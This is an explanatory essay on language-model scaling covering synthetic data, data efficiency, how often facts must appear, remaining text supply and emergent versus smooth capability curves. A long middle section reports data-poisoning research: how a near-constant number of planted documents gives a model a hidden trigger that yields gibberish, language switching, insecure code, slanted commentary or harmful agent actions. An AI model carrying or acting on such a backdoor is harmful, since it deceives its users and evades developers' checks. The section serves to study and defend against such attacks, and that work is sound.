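Developers who cannot find enough good text can have a model write it. In the best-known early attempt, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2023, *Textbooks Are All You Need*) trained phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters, on about 7 billion tokens. Most of this was code filtered for educational value, and about a billion tokens were textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of Python exercises, and beat much larger open models.

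Critics suspected that the exercises resembled the test too closely. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked this for a different benchmark, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, by writing a thousand new problems in the same style. Most leading models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Models in the phi family did worse at almost every size, which suggests that part of their score came from familiarity with the old problems.

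A second reason for caution about phi is that GPT-3.5 was trained on far more than 7 billion tokens before it generated phi-1's textbook data. Phi-1 could learn quickly from that data, but it benefited indirectly from the much larger volume of text used to train GPT-3.5.

Ardalani and colleagues tested synthetic text without this emphasis on exams. They had a language model rewrite web pages as clearer prose, as questions and answers or as textbook chapters, and measured the loss on ordinary text. Mixtures of rewritten and original pages gave a lower loss than either kind alone, and the best proportion changed with the amount of compute. Rewriting a page adds no facts, so the gain probably comes from stating the same content in another form.

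Models may also get progressively worse when they train on the output of other models, a problem called model collapse. *Hard Way, The Only Way* proves, for simple classifiers, that discarding most of the generated examples can prevent some of the damage. Consistent with this result, developers commonly check or filter what a model writes before they train on it. The supply of useful synthetic text therefore depends on how well people can tell good output from bad, which is easy for code and school mathematics but hard for history.

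### Learning from as much text as a child

The BabyLM challenge is an annual contest in data efficiency. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, which is about what a child hears. Because the rules limit the amount of text, any difference between entries must come from the method or the amount of compute.

In the first round, in 2023, the best entries used an improved network design and, on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding, beat models trained on trillions of words. Many teams ordered the text from simple to difficult to imitate childhood, mostly without success. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that the next round's winner combined next-token prediction with filling in hidden words, much like the training methods that get more out of repeated text. They also found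 a strong relationship between an entry's training compute and its average score.

So more compute helps even when the amount of text is fixed, because a model can train on the same words again. However, BabyLM's tests mostly concern language itself. A model trained only on 100 million words of children's speech and stories would not learn the melting point of tungsten, because no training method can recover a fact that the text does not contain.

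### How often a fact appears

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how many documents a model needs to learn a fact. For each question in a trivia test, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. To check whether the documents caused the difference, they retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to certain questions, and it did worse on those questions.

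That is a gain of about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. Going from ten documents to a hundred takes 90 more, while the same improvement from a thousand to ten thousand takes 9,000 more. A new document about an obscure river therefore helps about a hundred times as much with questions on its subject as a new document about a fairly well-known one. This pattern also explains why indiscriminate scaling keeps working, but slowly. Ten times as much web text, with the same mix of subjects, gives every fact ten times as many relevant documents and so a gain of about ten points, but most of the added documents cover subjects on which the model already does well.

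Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li studied the same question under tighter control in a series called *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how often a model had seen each fact. In *Part 3.1* (2023), a model that saw each biography in only one wording could recite it but could not answer questions about the person, even after fine-tuning on questions about other people. When the same facts appeared in several wordings, the model could answer. So when the aim is usable knowledge, repeating a document is a poorer substitute for new text than the loss figures suggest, and a rewritten copy may be better than an exact one.

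*Part 3.3* (2024) found that models stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter when they saw each fact enough times. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, the amount they stored from facts seen a hundred times fell by a factor of about 20, even though they saw the useful text as often as models trained without the junk. Marking each document with its source reversed much of this loss, because the models could learn which sources were useful.

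Models need many documents to learn trivia, but they can learn some things from far fewer. The poisoning experiments described next used a few hundred planted documents, regardless of how much other training data there was.

### How much text is left

Muennighoff and colleagues cite an Epoch AI forecast that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. It did not, and the forecasters had already revised their estimate. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion). They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The predicted date moved later partly because filtered web text had proved good enough to replace books and articles, and partly because training on the same text more than once had proved useful.

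Under the compute-optimal rule of 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over this stock of 300 trillion tokens suits a model with 15 trillion parameters and takes about 2.7 × 10^28 operations.

| Training run | Operations | Compute-optimal tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 6 × 10^23 | 1.4 trillion | 0.5% |
| Anthropic's stated ceiling for most of its 2026 models | 10^26 | 18 trillion | 6% |
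| Nesov's estimate for the model Anthropic plans to start in January 2027 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 71 trillion | 24% |

These shares are too high for the recent models, since part of their compute goes to reinforcement learning. They suggest that a developer could make one or two more large increases in scale before running out of text. Good text is scarcer. If a filter keeps one token in eleven, as the FineWeb classifier did, 300 trillion tokens shrink to about 26 trillion, and a run of 10^26 operations already needs most of that. Developers can then lower their standards, train on the same text several times or add synthetic text, and the experiments above indicate that repeating text a few times does little harm.

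Most of the world's languages have long been short of training text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that about 100 million tokens is a realistic total for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering one large web collection, less than a ten-thousandth of what Chinchilla was trained on. Other data can fill some of the gap. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English text helped as much as doubling the text, even on tasks that involved no code. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites experiments in which good text in a second language partly made up for a shortage in the first.

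## What the poisoning experiments show about learning from few documents

Developers train models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so somebody could plant pages that give a future model a hidden bad habit. Security researchers call this data poisoning. To find out how easy it is, researchers train their own models on text that contains a known number of planted documents. The experiments matter for the debate over scaling because they measure how many documents it takes to teach a model one new thing, and whether that number rises with the amount of other training text.

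Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, for example 0.1%, to poison a model. Under that assumption, poisoning a model trained on twenty times as much text would take twenty times as many planted documents.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. They trained each of the 24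 combinations three times, producing 72 models.

The planted documents taught a model to respond to one rare phrase with gibberish. To measure this, the team had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase at the end. Gibberish has a high perplexity because no token in it follows predictably from the one before, so the team counted the attack as a success if the phrase raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of all four sizes by the end of training. With 100, models did not reliably learn the response at any size.

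The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens, or about 300,000 words. The table shows how small a share of the compute-optimal training text that is.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted share with 250 documents | Training tokens per planted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 95,000 |
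| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 330,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

If the percentage had mattered, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 planted documents to match the smallest.

The charts in Anthropic's summary of the work also show that the 7-billion and 13-billion models began to respond after reading roughly 100 to 125 planted documents, whether their training text contained 250 or 500. The 13-billion model reached that point after about 120 billion tokens with 250 documents and about 60 billion with 500. This threshold probably also explains why 100 documents failed, since training ended just before the habit would have appeared.

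"Near-constant" slightly overstates the result for 250 documents. The 600-million-parameter model showed an effect only about three-quarters of the way through training, and its final rise in perplexity was about half that of the two largest models. With 500 documents, perplexity followed nearly the same course in all four model sizes.

### Changing only the amount of ordinary text

In the main runs, the larger models were also trained on more text, so those runs alone cannot separate the effect of model size from that of dilution. In the extra runs, the amount of ordinary text varied fourfold at each of the two smaller model sizes, and the habit appeared after about the same number of planted documents each time.

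Souly and colleagues also tested Pythia, an open model whose developers had published saved versions from different stages of its training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and taught it a different habit, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the planted examples' share of the training data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended on how many planted examples the model had read, regardless of the share. In another test, they resumed training after about a quarter, half and nearly all of the model's normal training, and it learned the habit about equally fast each time.

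The model needed more planted examples when many of them arrived in the same training step. A model adjusts its parameters once per step, so the team suspects that the model has to make a certain number of separate adjustments before the habit forms.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo on data sets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German in more than 80% of tests after 50 to 90 planted examples at every data set size. One formula that fits these results is

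success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of planted ones. Because β sits in an exponent of an exponent, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For a success rate of 80%, a hundredfold increase in n raises β by about a sixth, where a fixed percentage would raise it a hundredfold. (With its constants rounded as published, the formula puts the counts themselves too low, but this ratio does not depend on the 0.9.) Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

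The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, affected the number of planted examples needed much more than the amount of ordinary data did. Across the learning rates tested, that number ranged from 20 to 90.

### Do larger models learn more from each document?

Souly and colleagues explain the near-constant number of planted documents by two effects that offset each other. A larger model trains on more ordinary text, which dilutes the planted documents, but it also learns more from each example, as Kaplan's team had found for text in general.

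The smaller experiments suggest that ordinary documents only weakly dilute the effect of poisoned ones. An ordinary document doesn't contain the trigger phrase, so it carries no information about what should follow the phrase, and training on it mostly leaves the model's response to the phrase unchanged. If dilution is this weak, even a small gain in learning efficiency would keep the number of poisoned documents needed about the same as the training data grows.

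The gain from model size looks small. The 600-million-parameter models began to respond after roughly 150 to 250 planted documents, compared with 100 to 125 for models ten to twenty times as large. In one comparison, a smaller and a larger model read similar amounts of ordinary text. The 600-million model with double the usual text read 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion model with half the usual text read 20 billion. The larger model responded a little sooner, after 100 to 200 planted documents.

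*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a theory of why networks learn rare triggers. It analyses a single artificial neuron that sorts examples into two classes, and calculates how strong a trigger must be for the neuron to learn it as the share of planted examples shrinks. If the neuron's features stay fixed, a share 100 times smaller requires a trigger 10 times as strong. If the features adapt to the data, as they do in real networks, the neuron develops a detector for the trigger, and a trigger about 3 times as strong is enough.

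The theory gets the direction of the effect right but predicts more dilution than the experiments found. The planted share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest compute-optimal models. Even with adapting features, the theory would require a trigger about twice as strong to compensate, but the experiments used the same trigger throughout.

The clearest way to test the effect of model size is to train models of different sizes on the same data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 open-weight models from eight series, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were harmful. Depending on the data set, the harmful examples contained answers to dangerous requests, politically slanted commentary or insecure code. They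 then measured how much the harmful behaviour had increased after fine-tuning.

Larger models generally learned the behaviour faster. After five passes over the data, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on a 0-to-1 scale for answering dangerous requests and about 0.09 more for slanted commentary, assuming the analysis used natural logarithms. Larger models also seemed to learn to write insecure code faster, but that result could easily be due to chance.

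In Google's Gemma-2 series, larger versions were less susceptible than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues estimated a probability above 95% that this reverse trend is real for dangerous requests and for slanted commentary. They could not tell whether the larger versions were unusually robust or the smallest one unusually vulnerable. Without Gemma-2, the general trend was statistically significant for all three kinds of data.

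Part of the trend may reflect what the models had learned before they were trained on the harmful examples. The score for dangerous requests depends on how specific and convincing the answer is, as well as on the model's willingness to answer. A larger model that stops refusing can give a better answer because it learned more in earlier training, even if it learned no more from the harmful examples than a smaller model did.

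Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect of model size in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They planted a harder habit, in which a model working as an agent takes a harmful action when it meets a trigger. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted. After ordinary post-training, the more effective of two triggers produced the habit at least once in 32 attempts on 13%, 52% and 93% of test prompts, respectively. Hu and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through post-training, so the result may reflect retention as much as learning.

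An advocate of scale could answer Chollet's complaint about learning efficiency by arguing that scale helps a model learn more from each document, since larger models here learn from fewer examples. The evidence partly supports this. But where the training text stayed the same, the gain came from added parameters, so it gives no reason to expect that more text would make a model learn faster.

Learning to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase is close to memorising. Memorising is also the likely reason larger models suffered more from repeated text in the experiments by Lovelace's team. The poisoning experiments mostly test whether a model reproduces what it was shown, whereas Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns unfamiliar tasks.

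### Does volume still matter?

A sceptic could draw the opposite conclusion, that the volume of data is not what teaches a model. If a model learns the same habit from 250 documents whether it trains on 12 billion tokens or 260 billion, the other tokens contributed nothing to that habit.

That is a fair conclusion about one habit, but a model has to learn a great many things. If each takes a constant number of documents, the total grows with the number of things to learn. A million separate habits with 250 documents each would fill 420 billion tokens, more than the whole training set of the 13-billion-parameter model. This shows how a model could need a fixed number of documents per lesson and still need a large amount of text overall. It does not estimate that amount, because real documents teach several things at once.

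Conditions were also unusually favorable to the planted habit, because nothing in the ordinary text contradicted it. To test the effect of contradictory examples, Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned to switch to German and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the habit but did not remove it completely. Similar training almost eliminated it in Pythia. Further pretraining on ordinary text weakened it only slowly.

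Competing text does not always overwhelm planted text, however. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text favoring one well-known company over a rival that ordinary web text also compares it with, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and planted text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of those tokens. Unpoisoned models preferred the chosen company in 52% to 55% of comparisons.

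Converting those percentages into token counts lets us compare models trained on about the same amount of planted text. In each row of the table, the larger model was trained on roughly ten times as much ordinary text as the smaller one.

| Planted tokens (approximate) | Smaller model | Shift towards the chosen company | Larger model | Shift towards the chosen company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million | 9.5 points | 709 million | 11.1 points |
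| 560,000 | 150 million | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion | 11.2 points |
| 2.7 million | 65 million | 18.6 points | 709 million | 17.6 points |
| 5.6 million | 150 million | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion | 18.7 points |

In three of the four rows, the shifts differ by less than two points, so the number of planted tokens predicts the effect fairly well here too. In the other row, the larger model shifted noticeably less, as expected if dilution mattered. The preference was also easy to change because the unpoisoned models showed almost no preference either way. A planted claim that contradicted nearly everything else in the training text would be a harder test.

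After fine-tuning on clean examples, the larger models kept less of the preference. At the highest planted share, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift and the 1.3-billion-parameter model about 14%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with larger models more affected after post-training. The two studies used different planted behaviours, model sizes and post-training, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

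### A narrow habit is not general ability

The models did not have to learn much from the few planted documents. Producing gibberish takes no skill, and GPT-3.5 could already write German before it learned when to switch to it. In Bowen and colleagues' experiments, the models had learned most of what they needed for their harmful answers during pretraining. A few examples can be enough to connect a cue to an ability that a model already has, but learning that ability may have taken billions of tokens.

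The habits changed little else about the models. Souly and colleagues gave a poisoned Pythia model seven standard tests of reasoning and language, and its scores stayed within one percentage point of the original's. This suits an attacker, because the habit stays hidden. For the debate over scaling, the result means that a model can learn a new response from very few documents without becoming detectably better or worse on such tests.

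The percentage of bad text matters for how well a model predicts text in general, even though the number of documents matters for one rare trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share of the pretraining text and measured perplexity on clean text. They used larger shares than the studies of hidden habits because they wanted to measure overall damage. The increase in perplexity followed a power law in the corrupted share, with an exponent that changed with model size and over training.

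One reason for the difference is that perplexity is an average over all kinds of text, and corrupted documents compete with good ones on the same subjects. Halder and colleagues showed that, in a smooth model of training, small amounts of corruption should do damage proportional to the square of the corrupted share of the data. To get the fractional exponents they observed, they needed a theory in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information.

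### Harder habits and larger models

The 250-document result has not carried over to more complex behaviour. Hu and colleagues planted 250 documents in the training data of models of several sizes, each trained on about the compute-optimal amount of text, and the harmful habit they were trying to instil appeared in none of them. With 2,500 documents, it appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts. They tested for the habit after post-training, whereas the gibberish experiment tested models straight after pretraining. Some of the gap may therefore come from forgetting during post-training, but the experiment cannot show how much.

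With 50,000 documents, the habit appeared on 0.6% of prompts for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion model and 0.8% for the 4-billion model, which was trained on 100 billion tokens. The first two results support the idea that larger models learn more from each document, but the third contradicts it. Each figure comes from a single training run, and when Hu and colleagues repeated other experiments, results for the same model and trigger sometimes varied by a factor of 30. These three results are therefore not enough to determine whether the number of documents required stays constant for a harder habit.

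Nobody has tested whether the number of documents needed stays constant at the size of today's leading models either. The largest model in the original experiment had 13 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of Nesov's estimate for the largest models of September 2026. In a compute-optimal pretraining run of 10^26 operations, 250 planted documents would make up one token in 43 million, about one-seventieth of the smallest share tested. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold. The fine-tuning formula suggests that the number might rise very slowly with the amount of ordinary text, but the researchers fitted the formula to data sets of at most 100,000 examples.

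## Smooth curves and S-shaped curves in capability against scale

The poisoned models ignored the trigger phrase for much of their training, then began responding to it within a short stretch. Scores on ordinary tests often change in a similar way as models grow. They stay near zero or near chance, then climb steeply and level off, while the same models' loss falls smoothly. People who look only at the steep part may conclude that ability is exploding, or that it has run out if they see only the flat top. Either shape can come from the way the test turns answers into a score.

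### Ten correct steps in a row

Suppose that a task takes ten steps, that all ten must be right, and that the steps succeed or fail independently. A model that gets each step right with probability p then completes the task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on each step | Average steps correct out of ten | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 9.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
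| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the first row and the last, the model gets about two more steps right, but it completes eight times as many tasks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in compute halves a model's loss on each step of a ten-step task. The loss on a step is −ln(p), where p is the probability of getting that step right, so the share of completed tasks is e^(−10 × loss). The whole S-curve appears when the loss falls steadily over a wider range.

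| Compute | Loss per step | Accuracy on each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0125 | 99% | 88% |

The loss shows no sudden change in any row, yet the share of tasks completed rises from almost none to most, fastest around the middle of the table. A 100-step task would follow the same curve but would need about 2,000 times as much compute to reach each point. Real curves will not match this one exactly, because the steps in real tasks are not independent and a model that checks its work can recover from a mistake.

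### When the ceiling belongs to the test

In this example the curve levels off at 100%. Many tests have a lower ceiling because some of their questions are faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Some questions had the wrong option marked as correct, some had two right answers, and others referred to a missing equation. After adjusting for subject size, they estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors.

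A model that knew every answer would therefore score about 93.5%, plus whatever it gained on the faulty questions by luck or by having memorised the wrong key. Faulty questions can also make scores appear to plateau. In virology, where 57% of the questions checked were faulty, ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% overall, but between 86% and 93% on the sound questions alone.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4%, GPT-4o 88.7% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. Scores rose by more than 42 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but by fewer than four over the next two years. Measured against a ceiling of 93.5%, however, that smaller gain closed more than half of the remaining gap. Developers then stopped reporting MMLU scores. The benchmark is now saturated, as leading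 models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range so narrow that the differences could be noise.

METR's time-horizon test has no maximum score, but it can still saturate when models solve its hardest tasks. In the version METR used in early 2026, those tasks took people about 30 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of them, METR could no longer find an upper limit to what the model could do, and its range of plausible values ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. A chart of only the central estimates would not show this uncertainty, and it would not show a plateau either.

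### The dispute over emergent abilities

The flat start of the curve has caused more argument than the flat top. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. On a set of short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion.

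Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network design or the training objective was at fault and suggested changing them. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, then scored well above chance without those major changes. Greater scale was enough to improve on results that had seemed to show a limit of the method.

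Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring rules played a part. On six tasks, the loss on the correct answer improved at model sizes where the scores were still near chance. They thought scoring rules were at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps that could multiply errors.

A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of score probably explained the published cases. They took GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems and counted how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct. By this measure, the same answers improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that the small models did better than chance. With too few problems, a success rate like the 0.03%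 in the first row of the table above is indistinguishable from zero.

The Stanford team then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exactly correct string. The other gives credit only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option, and it can produce a jump even when the task doesn't involve a chain of steps. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-option question rises from 40% to 45%, 49% and 51% as the model grows, its score is zero, zero, zero and then one. When the team scored LaMDA models by the squared error of their probabilities, the jumps disappeared. The team could also create jumps on purpose. Networks that learned to read handwritten characters improved steadily, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly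 if they got credit only for reading a whole set correctly.

The Stanford team did not rule out emergent abilities, and later experiments found jumps that its explanation does not cover. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and school mathematics in both languages, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The two exam benchmarks showed the same pattern when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting correct choices. Models with the same loss did equally well whatever their size, so the threshold depended on the loss rather than the number of parameters.

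Chance in training can also make a smooth trend look abrupt. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add long numbers, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. They trained the models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into those that could do the longer sums and those that could not, with few in between, even when the team measured the loss instead of exact answers. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched suddenly from failure to success. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so whether they find a smooth line or a jump can depend on luck.

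The split also appeared in a rougher test on larger models. The team replaced the final layers of a half-billion-parameter model with random values and continued its training 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies could not answer in multiple-choice format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. Part of what looks like a sudden gain in knowledge on MMLU may therefore be a model learning the multiple-choice format.

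*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also observed sharp changes in continuous scores and inside networks during training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, largely agrees. Settling the dispute would help forecasters less than it might seem. Someone who wants a working program cares about completed tasks, and a smooth underlying measure predicts those only if the forecaster also knows how that measure relates to task completion.

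### Many abrupt skills, one smooth total

If individual skills arrive abruptly, the smooth fall in the loss needs an explanation. Gwern's was that the loss averages over a great many skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) formalized a similar idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They assumed that knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Training picks up the most useful pieces first. The kth piece helps to predict a share of the text proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant, so a few pieces help often and many others help only rarely.

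After a model has learned n pieces, its avoidable loss comes from the text that needs the missing ones. Adding up their shares gives

avoidable loss ∝ n^−α

which is a power law. With α = 0.4, learning ten times as many pieces removes about 60% of the avoidable loss. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, the loss follows the same power law in model size.

To model the effect of data, Michaud and colleagues assumed that a model learns a piece once it has seen a fixed number of examples that use it. Rarer pieces therefore need more text, and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)), where D is the amount of text. Souly and colleagues later found a similar pattern for a planted habit, which took a near-constant number of documents.

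"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes an artificial test with 500 kinds of puzzle, some of which turned up far more often than others. Solving a puzzle meant working out whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones was odd or even. As scale increased, the loss on any one kind of puzzle stayed flat and then dropped, while the total loss followed a power law.

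The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the Pythia models, loss on a few tokens dropped at one particular model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. The theory can explain this if most tokens draw on several pieces, although its inventors concede that an entirely smooth process might be a simpler explanation. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with longer training. For example, Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected Chinchilla fit has an exponent of 0.35 for parameters, from which the theory implies 0.26 for tokens, but the fitted value for tokens was 0.37.

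Even as a rough picture, the theory explains how tests can level off one after another while the loss keeps falling. Each test draws on only some of the pieces. Its score jumps if models learn those pieces at about the same scale, and climbs slowly if they learn them at widely different scales. Once a model has learned them all, its score can't rise any further, though more training still adds pieces that other tests need.

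### The best score for a given amount of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted S-curves to data from about 5,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the public ranking that Hooker used, and about 2,400 open-weight models that they tested themselves. The models they tested were released between April 2024 and March 2026. For each model, they estimated the compute used to pretrain its base model. They then asked how high a score developers could reach from that base after post-training.

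An average would answer a different question, because many models on the leaderboard are poor. The single best score is no better, because it may come from one freak result. One model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a curve that 98% of models at each level of compute should fall on or below. Their fitting procedure penalises the curve 49 times as heavily for lying below a model's score as for lying the same distance above it, so the curve settles near the top. Its formula is

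attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and a and β set where the climb happens and how steep it is.

The table gives the attainable scores at 10^24 operations, somewhat more than Chinchilla used. The last column shows whether curves fitted to earlier models also fit later ones.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 operations | Stable over time? |
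|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Mostly |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70.0% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 56.3% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest competition problems in a school mathematics set | 53.9% | No |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42.4% | Yes |

To test stability, they divided the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curve to one period and checked it against the next. On the four stable benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Because only 2% of models should lie above the curve, a two-point error could mean that twice as many did. Across all six benchmarks, the S-curve was off by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

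Mathematics was the clear exception. Newer models kept beating the curve fitted to older ones, and among models released after the leaderboard closed, the gains came mainly at the high-compute end. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of their data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models stayed well ahead. Training a model of 13 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens also takes about 10^24 operations, so the 53.9% in the table, which pools models from different periods, is probably far below what developers could reach by 2026.

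Post-training explains much of the difference. Base models already scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, so post-training could add little, but they scored far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. A developer can teach a small model a method for solving problems, but the model has limited room for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of about two bits of knowledge per parameter is consistent with this limit.

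These results also qualify Hooker's evidence that small models often beat large ones. Hooker used the first version of the leaderboard, and Zhang's team found that all six of its benchmarks had saturated by the third of the four periods they analysed. By then, extra compute brought little or no gain on any of them except MMLU. Small models can easily match large ones on a test where both score near the maximum. On the newer leaderboard, small models caught up in mathematics but not in knowledge.

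The curves are less reliable as forecasts. Many models are built on the same base model, with Llama 3 8B alone the base for more than 600 of those on the newer leaderboard, so the thousands of scores cover only a few dozen different amounts of compute. The team tested its curves only within the range of compute used to fit them. Any ceiling the curves show beyond that range comes from the formula, which always includes one.

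### Why many single tests are hard to predict

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (EMNLP 2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had related models' scores to their pretraining loss. Scores improved predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden jump.

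This conflicts less with Zhang's result than it appears to. Lourie and colleagues counted a test as predictable only if its scores followed a straight line against the loss, after a simple transformation if necessary. An S-curve fails that standard because a line fitted to its flat start does not predict the climb. Zhang's team fitted its curves to data that already included much of the climb. It also traced the best results among many post-trained models, which hides the failures of individual ones. Among base models alone, it found that larger ones often scored below smaller ones.

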